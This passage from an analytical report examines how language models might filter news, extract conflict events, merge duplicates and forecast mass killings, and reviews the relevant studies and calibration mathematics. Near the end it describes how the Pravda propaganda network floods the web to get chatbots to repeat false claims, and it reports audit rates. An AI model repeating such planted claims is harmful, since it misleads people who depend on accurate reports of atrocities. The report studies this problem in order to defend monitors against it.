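Dictionary systems need a new word list for each language. A language model can read many languages without one, and can process radio transcripts and long reports. But it still depends on local reporting, which Hart says has shrunk in some regions because of funding cuts and crackdowns on the press. ACLED has responded by building networks of local journalists and monitoring groups, which can find attacks the media missed.

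A monitor's sources affect which killings it finds. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of three kinds of records on violence in Guatemala. Newspapers concentrated on cities, human rights groups emphasised attacks with many casualties, and interviews with witnesses mostly covered the countryside. A monitor that used only newspapers would have missed much of the rural violence.

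Besides news, ACLED uses reports by international institutions, aid groups and human rights organisations. These can name victims and perpetrators, but they often come out months after the killings. If a report published in June describes killings in January, a system that uses the publication date as the event date will show a surge in June.

Displacement registers, which list people who have fled their homes, can reveal trouble in a district with no reporters. But the registers may not show whether people fled a massacre or a flood, and the numbers can jump because an aid agency has opened a new registration site. Police and court files may give exact names, dates and injuries. But when the state is doing the killing, the police may be taking part, and a missing file doesn't mean nothing happened. Official broadcasts are good evidence of what a government told people but weaker evidence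 of what took place. A coder should record a minister's threat as a threat, and attribute a minister's account of a battle to the minister.

These records can also be hard to interpret. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, which draws on work in South Sudan, describes incident records that use numbers for categories such as gender without defining them. A language model may supply a plausible meaning for these numbers, so it should be instructed to leave undefined codes blank.

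Older records may exist only as scans. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), Anderson, Benítez and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 32 questions about each of 235,000 scanned newspaper articles on violence in Colombia. When they checked 514 articles by hand, they found four in which the scanning software had produced unreadable text and the model had invented answers. They then excluded very short texts, which usually came from failed scans.

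Only 6 to 10 percent of the events in the newspaper dataset also appeared in the database of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory. This is partly because the center's data end in 2012, ten years before the newspaper articles do. Even so, the two records mostly contained different events from the same war, so a monitor that uses only one source is likely to miss many events.

### Discarding irrelevant text

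Suppose a monitor collects 10,000 articles a day and 10 of them are relevant. A filter with 95 percent recall and 99 percent specificity passes 9 or 10 of the relevant articles. It also passes 1 percent of the 9,990 irrelevant ones, or about 100, so only about 9 percent of the articles it passes are relevant.

A second check as accurate as the filter can remove almost all the irrelevant articles, but only if its errors are independent of the filter's. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated.

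| Checks | Relevant articles passed | Irrelevant articles passed | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Second check with independent errors | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| Second check that repeats half of the filter's errors | 9.3 | 50 | 16% |
| Second check that repeats all of them | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

For half of the remaining articles to be relevant, the second check could wrongly accept no more than about 9 percent of the filter's false positives. That would be hard to achieve with two similar models given similar instructions.

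In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of six models on two tasks. The models had to identify human rights violations in 1,000 Russian and Ukrainian posts from the messaging app Telegram, and attacks on human rights defenders in 1,000 English news reports. Half of the items in each set were positive cases. The researchers gave the instructions in up to seven languages for each set, including Burmese and Lingala, but left the posts and reports in their original languages. The test therefore shows how well a model follows instructions in Burmese, but it doesn't show whether the model would detect a massacre reported in a Burmese newspaper.

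The table includes F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect system.

| Model | Average F1 | False positives | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 | 5–8% | 28–35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 5–8% | 28–35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 5–8% | 28–35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.69 | 4% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | Unstable | Unstable |

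Nemkova and colleagues class the first four as commercial models, although DeepSeek-V3 is also free to download. Their text gives all four an F1 above 0.75, but their table lists 0.69 for GPT-4.1 mini. These four gave fairly consistent results across languages, but the two small open models did not. With instructions in Burmese or Lingala, the small models wrongly flagged more than 80 percent of the negative cases. An organisation that chose one of them to save money could spend far more checking the model's mistakes.

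At the error rates of the three best models, the filter in the example would pass about seven of the 10 relevant articles and 500 to 800 irrelevant ones. It would probably pass fewer irrelevant articles from ordinary news, because many of the Telegram posts without violations were about the war in Ukraine, which made them harder to reject than articles about football. Missing about 30 percent of violations would still be a serious problem for a monitor.

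All four commercial models also got the same 10 Telegram posts and 29 English reports wrong in every instruction language. If their errors were independent, their average error rates would make all four wrong on only five to ten texts per 1,000 in a single language, and fewer across all the languages. So checking one model with another company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Indirect descriptions caused some of the shared errors. One difficult post said only that a missile had also hit the Zaporizhzhia region, without mentioning civilians. Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) had already found in *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* that older models, like people, struggled with indirect references. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than any in these tests and would probably miss fewer violations, but a short post may not contain enough information for any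 reader to identify one.

### Extracting the facts

After filtering, the monitor has to identify who did what to whom, and small differences in wording can change how an event is classified. PLOVER, the codebook behind POLECAT, classifies announcing a hunger strike as a threat, holding one as a protest and ending one as a concession.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,033 examples that used this codebook. When the models had only the names of the 15 categories, their average F1 was 0.46. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63. That was well above an older dictionary system's score, but below the 0.82 of a specialised system with a hand-written decision tree.

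He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries for 312 examples. The definitions stayed the same, but 21 percent of the answers changed. A model that followed the definitions consistently would have given the same answers both times. Anyone who edits a monitor's instructions halfway through the year could therefore change its event counts without meaning to.

Language models have an advantage when there are few past examples to learn from, which matters for atrocity monitoring because the worst events are rare. In *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of conflict reports from the Horn of Africa, most of the language models did much better than models trained for the task at recognising violence linked to climate, for which there was little training data. GPT-4 also had the best score for communal and ethnic conflict, with an F1 of 0.74.

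A monitor also has to distinguish battles from attacks on civilians. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. Four small general models were 62 to 79 percent accurate, while two models the researchers had trained on ACLED's African data reached 94 to 97 percent. Gemma 3 4B, one of the general models, labelled up to 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians. A monitor with that error rate would report attacks on civilians in almost any war. Some errors also varied with whether the attacker was a state.

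The trained models may not score as high on raw news, because Muki and Owolabi used short event descriptions in which ACLED's staff had already reduced the reports to the main facts.

Anderson and colleagues' test is closer to a monitor's work because it began with newspaper articles. In the 514 articles they checked, GPT-4o mini gave the right location 98.6 percent of the time. It misidentified or missed the armed group in 3.5 percent of articles and gave the wrong number of victims in 10.3 percent. Narrow questions worked better than broad ones. For example, the model sometimes identified the FARC, then Colombia's largest rebel group, as a participant even when it failed to answer a general question about who the attacker was.

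These results apply only to relatively simple articles. The model often confused victims, places and armed groups when an article described several attacks, so the researchers removed 59,380 such articles. They assumed that other articles had covered each attack separately. An atrocity monitor can't safely make that assumption, because a single report listing a month of raids may be the only account of those raids.

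### Counting the dead

In one of its errors, GPT-4o mini recorded 14 victims from an article that reported 14 deaths and 23 injuries. That error would not affect a monitor that counts only deaths. But if a model regularly counted injured people as dead, its total could pass the 1,000-death threshold for a mass killing too early.

Totals can differ even when every report is read correctly. When reports conflict, ACLED (2023) records the lowest figure and revises it if better evidence appears. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, another major source of hand-coded data, also makes conservative estimates when in doubt, according to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024).

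GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* describes a service that uses AI to code news into ACLED's categories. The service is still in beta, and its documentation gives no error rates. It records the death toll that its sources best support, which is not always the lowest. If ten attacks each had one report of 30 deaths and another of 47, ACLED's rule of using the lowest report would give a total of 300, while GDELT Cloud's could give as many as 470. An analyst who switched from ACLED to GDELT Cloud could mistake this difference for an escalation.

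### Merging duplicate reports

If five articles describe a massacre of 200 people and a monitor records five massacres, it will count 1,000 deaths. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) explains that the event database GDELT can create several rows for one news event, because it makes a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of action. GDELT listed 59,422 protest events in India in 2016, while ACLED listed about 9,600 and ICEWS about 8,500.

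Software can look for duplicates by measuring how similar two reports are in meaning. But *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that "30 killed" and "47 killed" score as very similar. The paper's system therefore merges two statements only if a second model finds that each implies the other, and it marks contradictions for later attention. Without this check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90 to 71 percent.

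Event data need a different rule from the one used to merge claims. Reports of "30 killed" and "47 killed" may describe the same massacre before and after rescuers found more bodies. If they do, a monitor should merge them into one event and keep both figures.

To find duplicates, Anderson and colleagues labelled 2,245 articles by hand and trained a model to compare their wording, places and dates. In a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the model identified 95 percent of the matches but wrongly matched 28 percent of the pairs that described different events. Nearly all pairs in a large archive describe different events, so that error rate would produce a huge number of false matches. The researchers therefore accepted only matches that the model scored at 0.95 or higher.

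They chose that cut-off because it removed about the same share of articles as the hand labelling did. This makes the total number of events plausible, but it doesn't show that the model merged the right articles. Merging too much could record massacres in two neighbouring villages as one event and hide a campaign of killing.

### Keeping the source and asking a person

A record should quote the sentence that supports it, so that a reviewer can check a death toll in seconds. GDELT Cloud links its events to news articles, but a link alone is not enough, because a model can attach a real article to a claim that the article doesn't make. Software can at least check that a quoted sentence appears in the source. When reports of the same event are merged, the record should keep links to all of them and show which ones merely repeat the same news agency story.

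Monitors should also store copies of their sources, since web pages disappear. Copyright may prevent them from publishing the copies, which would make it harder for outsiders to check how events were coded.

People can't review every record, so the monitor has to select which ones to send them. GDELT Cloud gives each event a confidence score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for ambiguous or indirect sources. Such scores can miss errors that the model makes confidently. Another method is to have the model code each report twice, with the codebook in a different order the second time, and send a person the cases where the answers differ. At the rate He and colleagues found, this would be about a fifth of the records. Some of the answers that agree would still be wrong.

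In the example of 10,000 articles a day, a person who spent five minutes on each article that passed the filter would need about nine hours. Adding a second check whose errors were independent of the filter's would reduce that to 50 minutes.

Reviewers who see only what the filter passed can't find what it missed. Only about one in 20,000 of the discarded articles would be relevant, so someone who read a random sample of 100 a day would find one roughly every 200 days. It would be faster to start with attacks that ACLED or a local group has documented and check whether the monitor found them.

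### When recorded violence rises but real violence does not

Suppose a militia attacks two villages every week and three news outlets cover each attack. Then a foreign minister visits the region, and nine outlets start covering each attack. The number of reports triples from 6 to 18 a week, although the violence has not changed. If software removes 90 percent of the duplicate reports, the monitor's weekly count still rises from 2.4 to 3.6, an apparent increase of 50 percent.

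Better collection can make violence appear to rise. If a monitor adds local radio stations in March, it will find attacks in March that it would have missed in February. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative warns that areas with strong reporting networks may appear more dangerous than remote areas where nobody is recording the violence. ACLED sometimes adds many older events for a country on a single day, so an analyst who counted events by the date they entered the database would see a surge on that day.

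Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about why areas of Africa that gained mobile phone coverage also had more recorded violence. Some political scientists argued that phones helped armed groups organise, while others suspected that phones made attacks easier to report. Razakason and colleagues describe a later test limited to attacks with many deaths, which the press tends to report with or without phones. The link with phone coverage remained, so better reporting probably doesn't explain all of it.

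Reporting delays can hide a rise in violence. Razakason and colleagues compared weekly versions of ACLED's data for Africa. For the week of 17 June 2024, the version from the end of June listed 445 events, and the December version listed 870. If violence had doubled that week, the first count would have looked almost normal next to the complete figures for earlier weeks. ACLED added deadlier events sooner, which helps early warning, but events in more repressive countries tended to take longer.

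Technical failures can also leave gaps in the data that are mistaken for lulls in violence. GDELT's published files have an unexplained gap from 14 June to 1 July 2025, according to *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026). *ReGKG-2025* (2026) recovered more than 280,000 usable articles from web archives to help fill it. But reconstructed records don't fully match GDELT's own. When the agreement study rebuilt records from other periods and compared them with the originals, the F1 score was 0.66 for locations and 0.42 for organisations.

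Analysts can guard against these errors by measuring trends with a fixed set of sources. Before adding a source or changing the model, they can test the change on earlier months to see how much it alters the count. They can also save each week's first count and compare it with previous weeks' first counts instead of their current totals, which may have grown for months. The monitor should not raise an alarm over a surge that disappears after these corrections.

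## Turning evidence into calibrated probabilities

An analyst with an accurate record of recent attacks still has to estimate how likely a mass killing is. Asking a language model is the quickest way to get an estimate. The model will always produce a number, but officials can base an alarm on it only if the model's estimates are well calibrated.

### Two older models on 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Poli Nemkova of the University of North Texas tested whether two large language models could predict when violence would get worse. The study covers 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. For each country and 30-day period, the models had to predict, yes or no, whether deaths would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. Nemkova compared methods on the latest 40 percent of each country's record, a total of 660 cases. Deaths exceeded the threshold in 132 of them,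 or 20 percent.

The models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both from 2024. At first they received only the country's name and the dates, so they had to rely on their training data. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression that used no country names. Its eleven features described the previous 30 days of violence, including total deaths, the deadliest event and whether violence was rising.

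The study's main measure is F1, calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The hits and false alarms in the table follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports for each group of countries.

| Method | Escalations caught, of 132 | False alarms, of 528 quiet cases | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
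| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 30% | 0.402 |
| Llama, country name only | 110 | 346 | 24% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 68 | 205 | 25% | 0.333 |
| Flag every case | 132 | 528 | 20% | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 42 | 159 | 21% | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 24 | 130 | 16% | 0.168 |

GPT-4o's F1 score was no better than it would have been if the model had flagged every case. Llama scored higher, but it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the quiet cases. Both models' scores fell when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts for each country. They raised fewer false alarms, but their correct alarms fell even more sharply. With the counts, only 16 percent of GPT-4o's alarms were correct, a smaller share than if it had flagged cases at random.

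The regression did best, but it wasn't a strong forecaster either. It raised more than two false alarms for every escalation it correctly predicted, in data where one case in five was an escalation. An alarm multiplied the odds of escalation by about 1.75. The same multiplier would raise a 1.4 percent risk of mass killing to 2.4 percent.

Nemkova attributes the models' failure to uneven news coverage. Myanmar had 0.29 English-language articles per recorded conflict event, while Israel had 63.9, a gap reported in the study as 224-fold. In the seven countries with at most two articles per event, Llama flagged all 210 cases, although deaths escalated in only 53. In the four countries with more than ten articles per event (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o flagged none of the 120 cases and missed all five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent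 and peaceful ones instead of forecasting changes from month to month.

The country results support that conclusion better than they support the explanation. Llama also flagged every case in Ukraine and in Israel, the most covered country in the study. Frequent violence lowers a country's ratio of articles to events, so the least-covered countries are also places with long wars, and Llama may have associated their names with war. GPT-4o's failure in the most-covered group is based on only five events, four in Iran and one in Israel. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish what caused the pattern.

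The study's design limits how far its scores apply to a monitor. Both models are old, and neither was given any news. The event counts they received left out deaths and stopped before the final 30 days, which the regression could use. The models gave yes-or-no answers, so the test did not measure whether their probabilities would have been accurate. Escalation is also much more common than the onset of a mass killing, and many of these countries were already at war.

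An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), did supply news. GPT-4 and Llama 2 forecast the next month's violence in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran, once from memory and once with a summary of three months of news and weekly death counts. The added material brought GPT-4's estimates of deaths closer to the truth in Israel and Iran but made them worse in Somalia. Llama 2 gained little overall. Both models are now several generations old.

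### Stronger models with search

AI systems have improved quickly at general forecasting since then. ForecastBench continually compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

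In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, slightly earlier than expected. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The human benchmark is uncertain because the institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and has extrapolated their scores since.

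Tournaments with live human opponents show a similar change. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another tournament, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

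Critics doubt that all of this skill is the models' own. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the site's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they received and that none clearly beat it. A monitor watching for a first mass killing in Guinea would seldom have a market price to copy.

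AI systems have also done well on ForecastBench questions that have no market to copy, so copying can't explain everything. These questions are about how a published figure will change, and some of the figures come from ACLED. The institute suggests that models have an advantage here because the questions require looking up data and establishing base rates. The results are encouraging for atrocity forecasting, though the July announcement gives no separate score for conflict.

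There were also too few questions to test forecasts of rare events. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs FutureEval, found that the bots were 2.5 points behind the professionals on the 63 yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 tournament. If every question had been about an event as rare as a mass killing, the expected number of events would have been less than one. An official therefore can't use near parity on ordinary questions to judge whether a 3 percent forecast for Chad should have been 1 percent or 9 percent.

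*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested leading models on 42 questions about the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 points in the war, the models were given only news that was already public. They initially predicted that the war would be contained quickly. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political situations with many actors, and forecasting mass killing depends heavily on judging such situations.

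More news does not always improve a forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested models on 25 geopolitical questions with and without news snippets. With the news, GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 84 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 84 to 80 percent, and GPT-4.1's fell from 88 to 76 percent. When asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June, one model first answered no with 85 percent confidence. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it switched to yes with 65 percent confidence and was wrong. A monitor that was swayed in the same way by threats and rumours of mobilisation would raise most of its false alarms in tense periods, when such reports are more common.

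The study's probability scores are less reliable than its examples. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If every probability had agreed with its answer, the score could not have been above 0.34. Karkar and Chopra may have scored some confident "no" answers as confident predictions of "yes".

Officials also need conditional forecasts, because the rule for weighing false alarms against missed killings uses the risk if nobody intervenes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that models probably still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions.

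### What miscalibration does to rare events

Suppose a model gives each of 30 countries a 20 percent chance of a new mass killing within a year, when the true chance is 4 percent. It predicts six onsets, but only about one happens. With an alarm threshold of 5 percent, the model would raise alarms for all 30 countries, even though the true risk in each is below the threshold.

An error that large would show up quickly. If the risk were 20 percent in each country, and the countries were independent, the chance of seeing at most one onset would be only 1 percent. Smaller errors could go unnoticed for years, because distinguishing a stated risk of 4 percent from a true risk of 2 percent would take nearly 400 forecasts, or about 13 yearly lists of 30 countries.

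Researchers often summarise calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compare the average forecast in each group, $\bar p_m$, with the share of events that happened, $\bar o_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left|\bar o_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. An average error of a few percentage points is good for most questions but large for an event as rare as mass killing. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, where success rates could range from 0 to 100 percent. If a monitor's estimates for mass killing were all 3 points too high, an average risk of 1.4 percent would become 4.4 percent, and the monitor would predict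 about seven onsets a year worldwide instead of two.

No one seems to have published a test of whether events that leading models give a 1 to 5 percent chance happen that often. Until someone does, a low probability from a language model is better evidence of how the model ranks countries by risk than of how great the danger is.

### Why the Brier score hardly helps

The Brier score is the usual measure of probability forecasts:

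$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If mass killings begin in 1.4 percent of countries a year, a forecaster who gives every country 1.4 percent will score about 0.014. That is about a sixth of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, and it requires no knowledge of any country. The score is low because nearly every question has the same answer.

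The table compares four invented forecasters over 168 countries. It assumes that two-thirds of onsets occur in the 30 highest-ranked countries, as in the Early Warning Project's tests. The last column gives the log score, the average negative logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent for every country | 0.0140 | Infinite |
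| 1.4 percent for every country | 0.0138 | 0.074 |
| 5.2 percent for the top 30, 0.6 percent for the rest | 0.0135 | 0.065 |
| 20 percent for the top 30, 0.6 percent for the rest | 0.0174 | 0.082 |

A ranking that finds two-thirds of onsets improves the Brier score by only 0.0003, or about 2 percent. One unexpected onset in a single year would change the score by more than that. The Brier score also barely penalises a forecaster who never warns anyone. It penalises overestimating the risk far more, so training a monitor to minimise this score could produce one that hardly ever raises an alarm.

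The log score separates the second and third forecasters more clearly, by about 11 percent, and gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. A language model that rounds small risks down to zero would incur that penalty at the first onset it had rated at zero. The last two forecasters rank the countries identically, yet the overconfident one scores worse on both measures than someone who gives every country 1.4 percent. Evaluators therefore need to report ranking and calibration separately.

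### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's forecasts are consistently too high, an analyst can correct them afterwards. Logistic recalibration, a form of a method called Platt scaling, adjusts the log odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's forecast and $p'$ is the corrected one. The analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past forecasts to their outcomes. Changing $a$ moves every forecast up or down, and setting $b$ below 1 shrinks the differences between them.

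If the model forecasts 20 percent when the correct probability is 4 percent, and $b$ is 1, then $a$ is −1.79. The correction divides the odds by six, so a forecast of 50 percent becomes 14 percent and a forecast of 5 percent becomes 0.9 percent. A country would then need an uncorrected forecast of at least 24 percent to reach an alarm threshold of 5 percent.

As long as $b$ is positive, the correction doesn't change the countries' ranking. It would prevent many false alarms for an official who uses a probability threshold, but an analyst who always reviews the top 30 would review the same 30 countries.

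Estimating the correction requires past onsets. After a year with two onsets, the estimate of $a$ would be so uncertain that the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction. Ten years of onsets at that rate would reduce the factor to about 1.5, but developers replace their models far more often than once a decade. Running a new model on old cases is faster, but its training data may include their outcomes.

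Analysts could instead fit the correction to more common events, such as coups or armed clashes, and apply it to mass killing, but it may not work as well there. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard corrections made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from a different prediction market. The paper's own method, which trains a second, much smaller language model to correct the first, performed better.

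*CHAIN* (2026) calls calibration a "critical bottleneck" and tries to correct a model's reasoning before the model gives a probability. Models tend to give distant background as much weight as immediate causes, so the method maps how pieces of evidence are related in cause and time. The paper reports better calibration and accuracy on eight sets of forecasting questions. For an atrocity monitor, this approach would mean distinguishing an old ethnic grievance from an order to move troops this week.

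### Starting from the statistical ranking

A language model can forecast from the news alone, or it can start with the Early Warning Project's estimate and adjust it. The second approach gives the model a base rate for similar countries. *Scalable Delphi* reported low calibration errors for forecasts made with comparable reference data, since its models saw the results of similar AI agents before estimating a new agent's results.

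Metaculus uses a weaker version of the same idea. It prompts its own bots to consider what will happen if nothing changes, and tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to that outcome. This should reduce false alarms about rare events, but it can also lead forecasters to dismiss something new. Alexander notes that AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, although top human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5 percent chance.

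A monitor that starts from someone else's estimate may simply copy it, as GPT-4.5's near-perfect correlation with market prices suggests, and so add nothing to the ranking. It may also make the estimate worse, as most of the forecasters that Dominus examined did with their starting number. However, a market price already reflects that day's news, while the Early Warning Project's estimate rests on data that are about a year old when it is published. A monitor with current news therefore has much more room to improve on the Project's estimate.

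Raising the estimates for some countries must also be balanced by lowering them for others. Suppose the ranking correctly gives 30 countries an average risk of 4 percent, and recent news leads the monitor to triple the odds in six of them, raising their risk from 4 to 11 percent. If that increase is justified, those six account for about 0.67 of the 1.2 expected onsets, so the average for the other 24 must fall to 2.2 percent. A monitor that raises some estimates and never lowers any will predict too many onsets, even if each increase looks sensible by itself. This mistake is easy to make with news, because outlets report massacres but rarely report that a tense district stayed calm.

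With a 5 percent threshold, the balanced monitor would flag six of the 30 countries and raise about eight false alarms per hit, compared with 24 if officials acted in all 30. It would miss 44 percent of the onsets across the 30 countries. A free-standing forecast of 20 percent for each country would flag all 30 and remove no false alarms.

Models may also adjust too little. Li and colleagues cite EvolveCast, a 2025 study that found models changed their forecasts inconsistently and too cautiously when given new evidence. An operator could set the size of each adjustment in advance, using likelihood ratios for events such as coups, but would have to leave out events that the ranking already includes. Any error in the ranking's own probabilities, whose average is below the historical rate, would also carry over into the adjusted forecasts.

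Limiting the adjustment would prevent a single rumour from setting off an alarm. If the monitor could at most triple the odds, a country starting at 0.5 percent would never rise above 1.5 percent. Reaching 5 percent would take a tenfold increase. The limit would suppress most false alarms from low-risk countries, but also any correct warning from a country the ranking had misjudged. An operator could send large adjustments in low-risk countries to an analyst instead of discarding them.

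A third approach is to calculate the probability with a statistical model and use the language model only to supply inputs. Mueller and colleagues turn news into numbers and use a statistical model to weight them. A language model could add more specific inputs, such as whether officials threatened a particular group that month. Nemkova's results support this approach, because the regression made better use of figures on recent violence than either language model did. But researchers would have to estimate the new weights from the same small number of onsets, and they would first need to score decades of old news consistently.

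## Guarding against planted, false and missing reports

If a monitor changes its forecasts as news arrives, anyone who can publish news can influence them. A government that is killing civilians gains time when reports don't reach the outside world. An armed group can discredit its enemy by inventing a massacre or inflating the death toll of a real one. Foreign powers may also want atrocities they can cite to help justify an intervention.

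Hidden killings cause monitors to miss the start of an atrocity, and invented reports cause false alarms. Operators can't solve both problems by demanding more evidence before each alarm, because that would make hidden killings even harder to detect.

### Invented massacres and false labels

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl told members of the US Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and left them to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International endorsed it but later withdrew its support. In 1992 it emerged that the girl was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington and that a public relations firm had helped arrange the testimony. A monitor reading the news in late 1990 would have found a president, a human rights organisation and many newspapers repeating the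 claim.

The war in Sudan has produced newer examples. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, describes a BBC investigation of a network of fake accounts that published more than 47,000 posts, many highlighting the United Arab Emirates' support for Somalia. The accounts also alleged that Sudan's army had massacred people in the city of Al Obeid. Major international media and the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found no verified evidence of such a massacre.

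Other posts mislabel real killings. According to Middle East Eye, Beam found accounts that reused images of abuses by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in El Fasher and presented them as Islamist violence against Christians. A monitor that used that label could falsely report the start of a second mass killing, with a different perpetrator and victim group.

### Synthetic video among real video

When the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported dozens of videos that showed its fighters killing people and committing other serious abuses. Fake videos circulated at the same time. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced one clip, of a woman holding a child in front of two armed soldiers, to a "creative AI specialist" who had labelled it as AI-generated. A Syrian influencer with 2.4 million Instagram followers used the clip despite that label.

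DW also examined a video with almost 13 million views that supposedly showed RSF fighters terrorising a mother and her children. The video was real, but someone had posted it on TikTok on 12 September, over a month before the city fell. DW's language experts concluded from the dialogue that the men belonged to the army, the RSF's enemy, and were asking the woman where she came from.

Software that detects AI-generated video could not have exposed the second clip, because nothing in it was synthetic. Detectors also disagree. When Soch Fact Check ran a clip through several of them, one gave a 31.5 percent probability that it was synthetic and flagged it, because its threshold was 30 percent. Another gave 47 percent and found no strong signs of AI. Two more gave 67 and 95 percent. For a video said to show hundreds of people buried alive in Sudan, Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, combined a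 detector's score of 81.6 percent with the visible evidence of malformed hands.

### Propaganda in bulk

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also cites a March 2025 study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, in which chatbots repeated the network's stories about a third of the time.

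A test the following month found a much smaller effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Of these answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The paper criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered, which researchers call data voids.

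More recent tests fall between these two results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the British think tank Demos's study of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late leader of Russia's Wagner paramilitaries founded the organisation, which presents itself as a human rights group. NewsGuard also regularly audits false claims in the news, most recently in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

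| Test | Date | Origin of the false claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, cited by Alliance for Securing Democracy | March 2025 | Pravda network | About 33% of answers echoed them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | Pravda network | 5% supported them |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Various, on topics in the news | More than 28% repeated them |
| NPR | July 2026 | China, Iran and Russia | About 25% failed to debunk them fully |
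| Demos, described by Nilsson-Julien | Published July 2026 | Fake human rights group | 16.6% treated them as legitimate or endorsed them |

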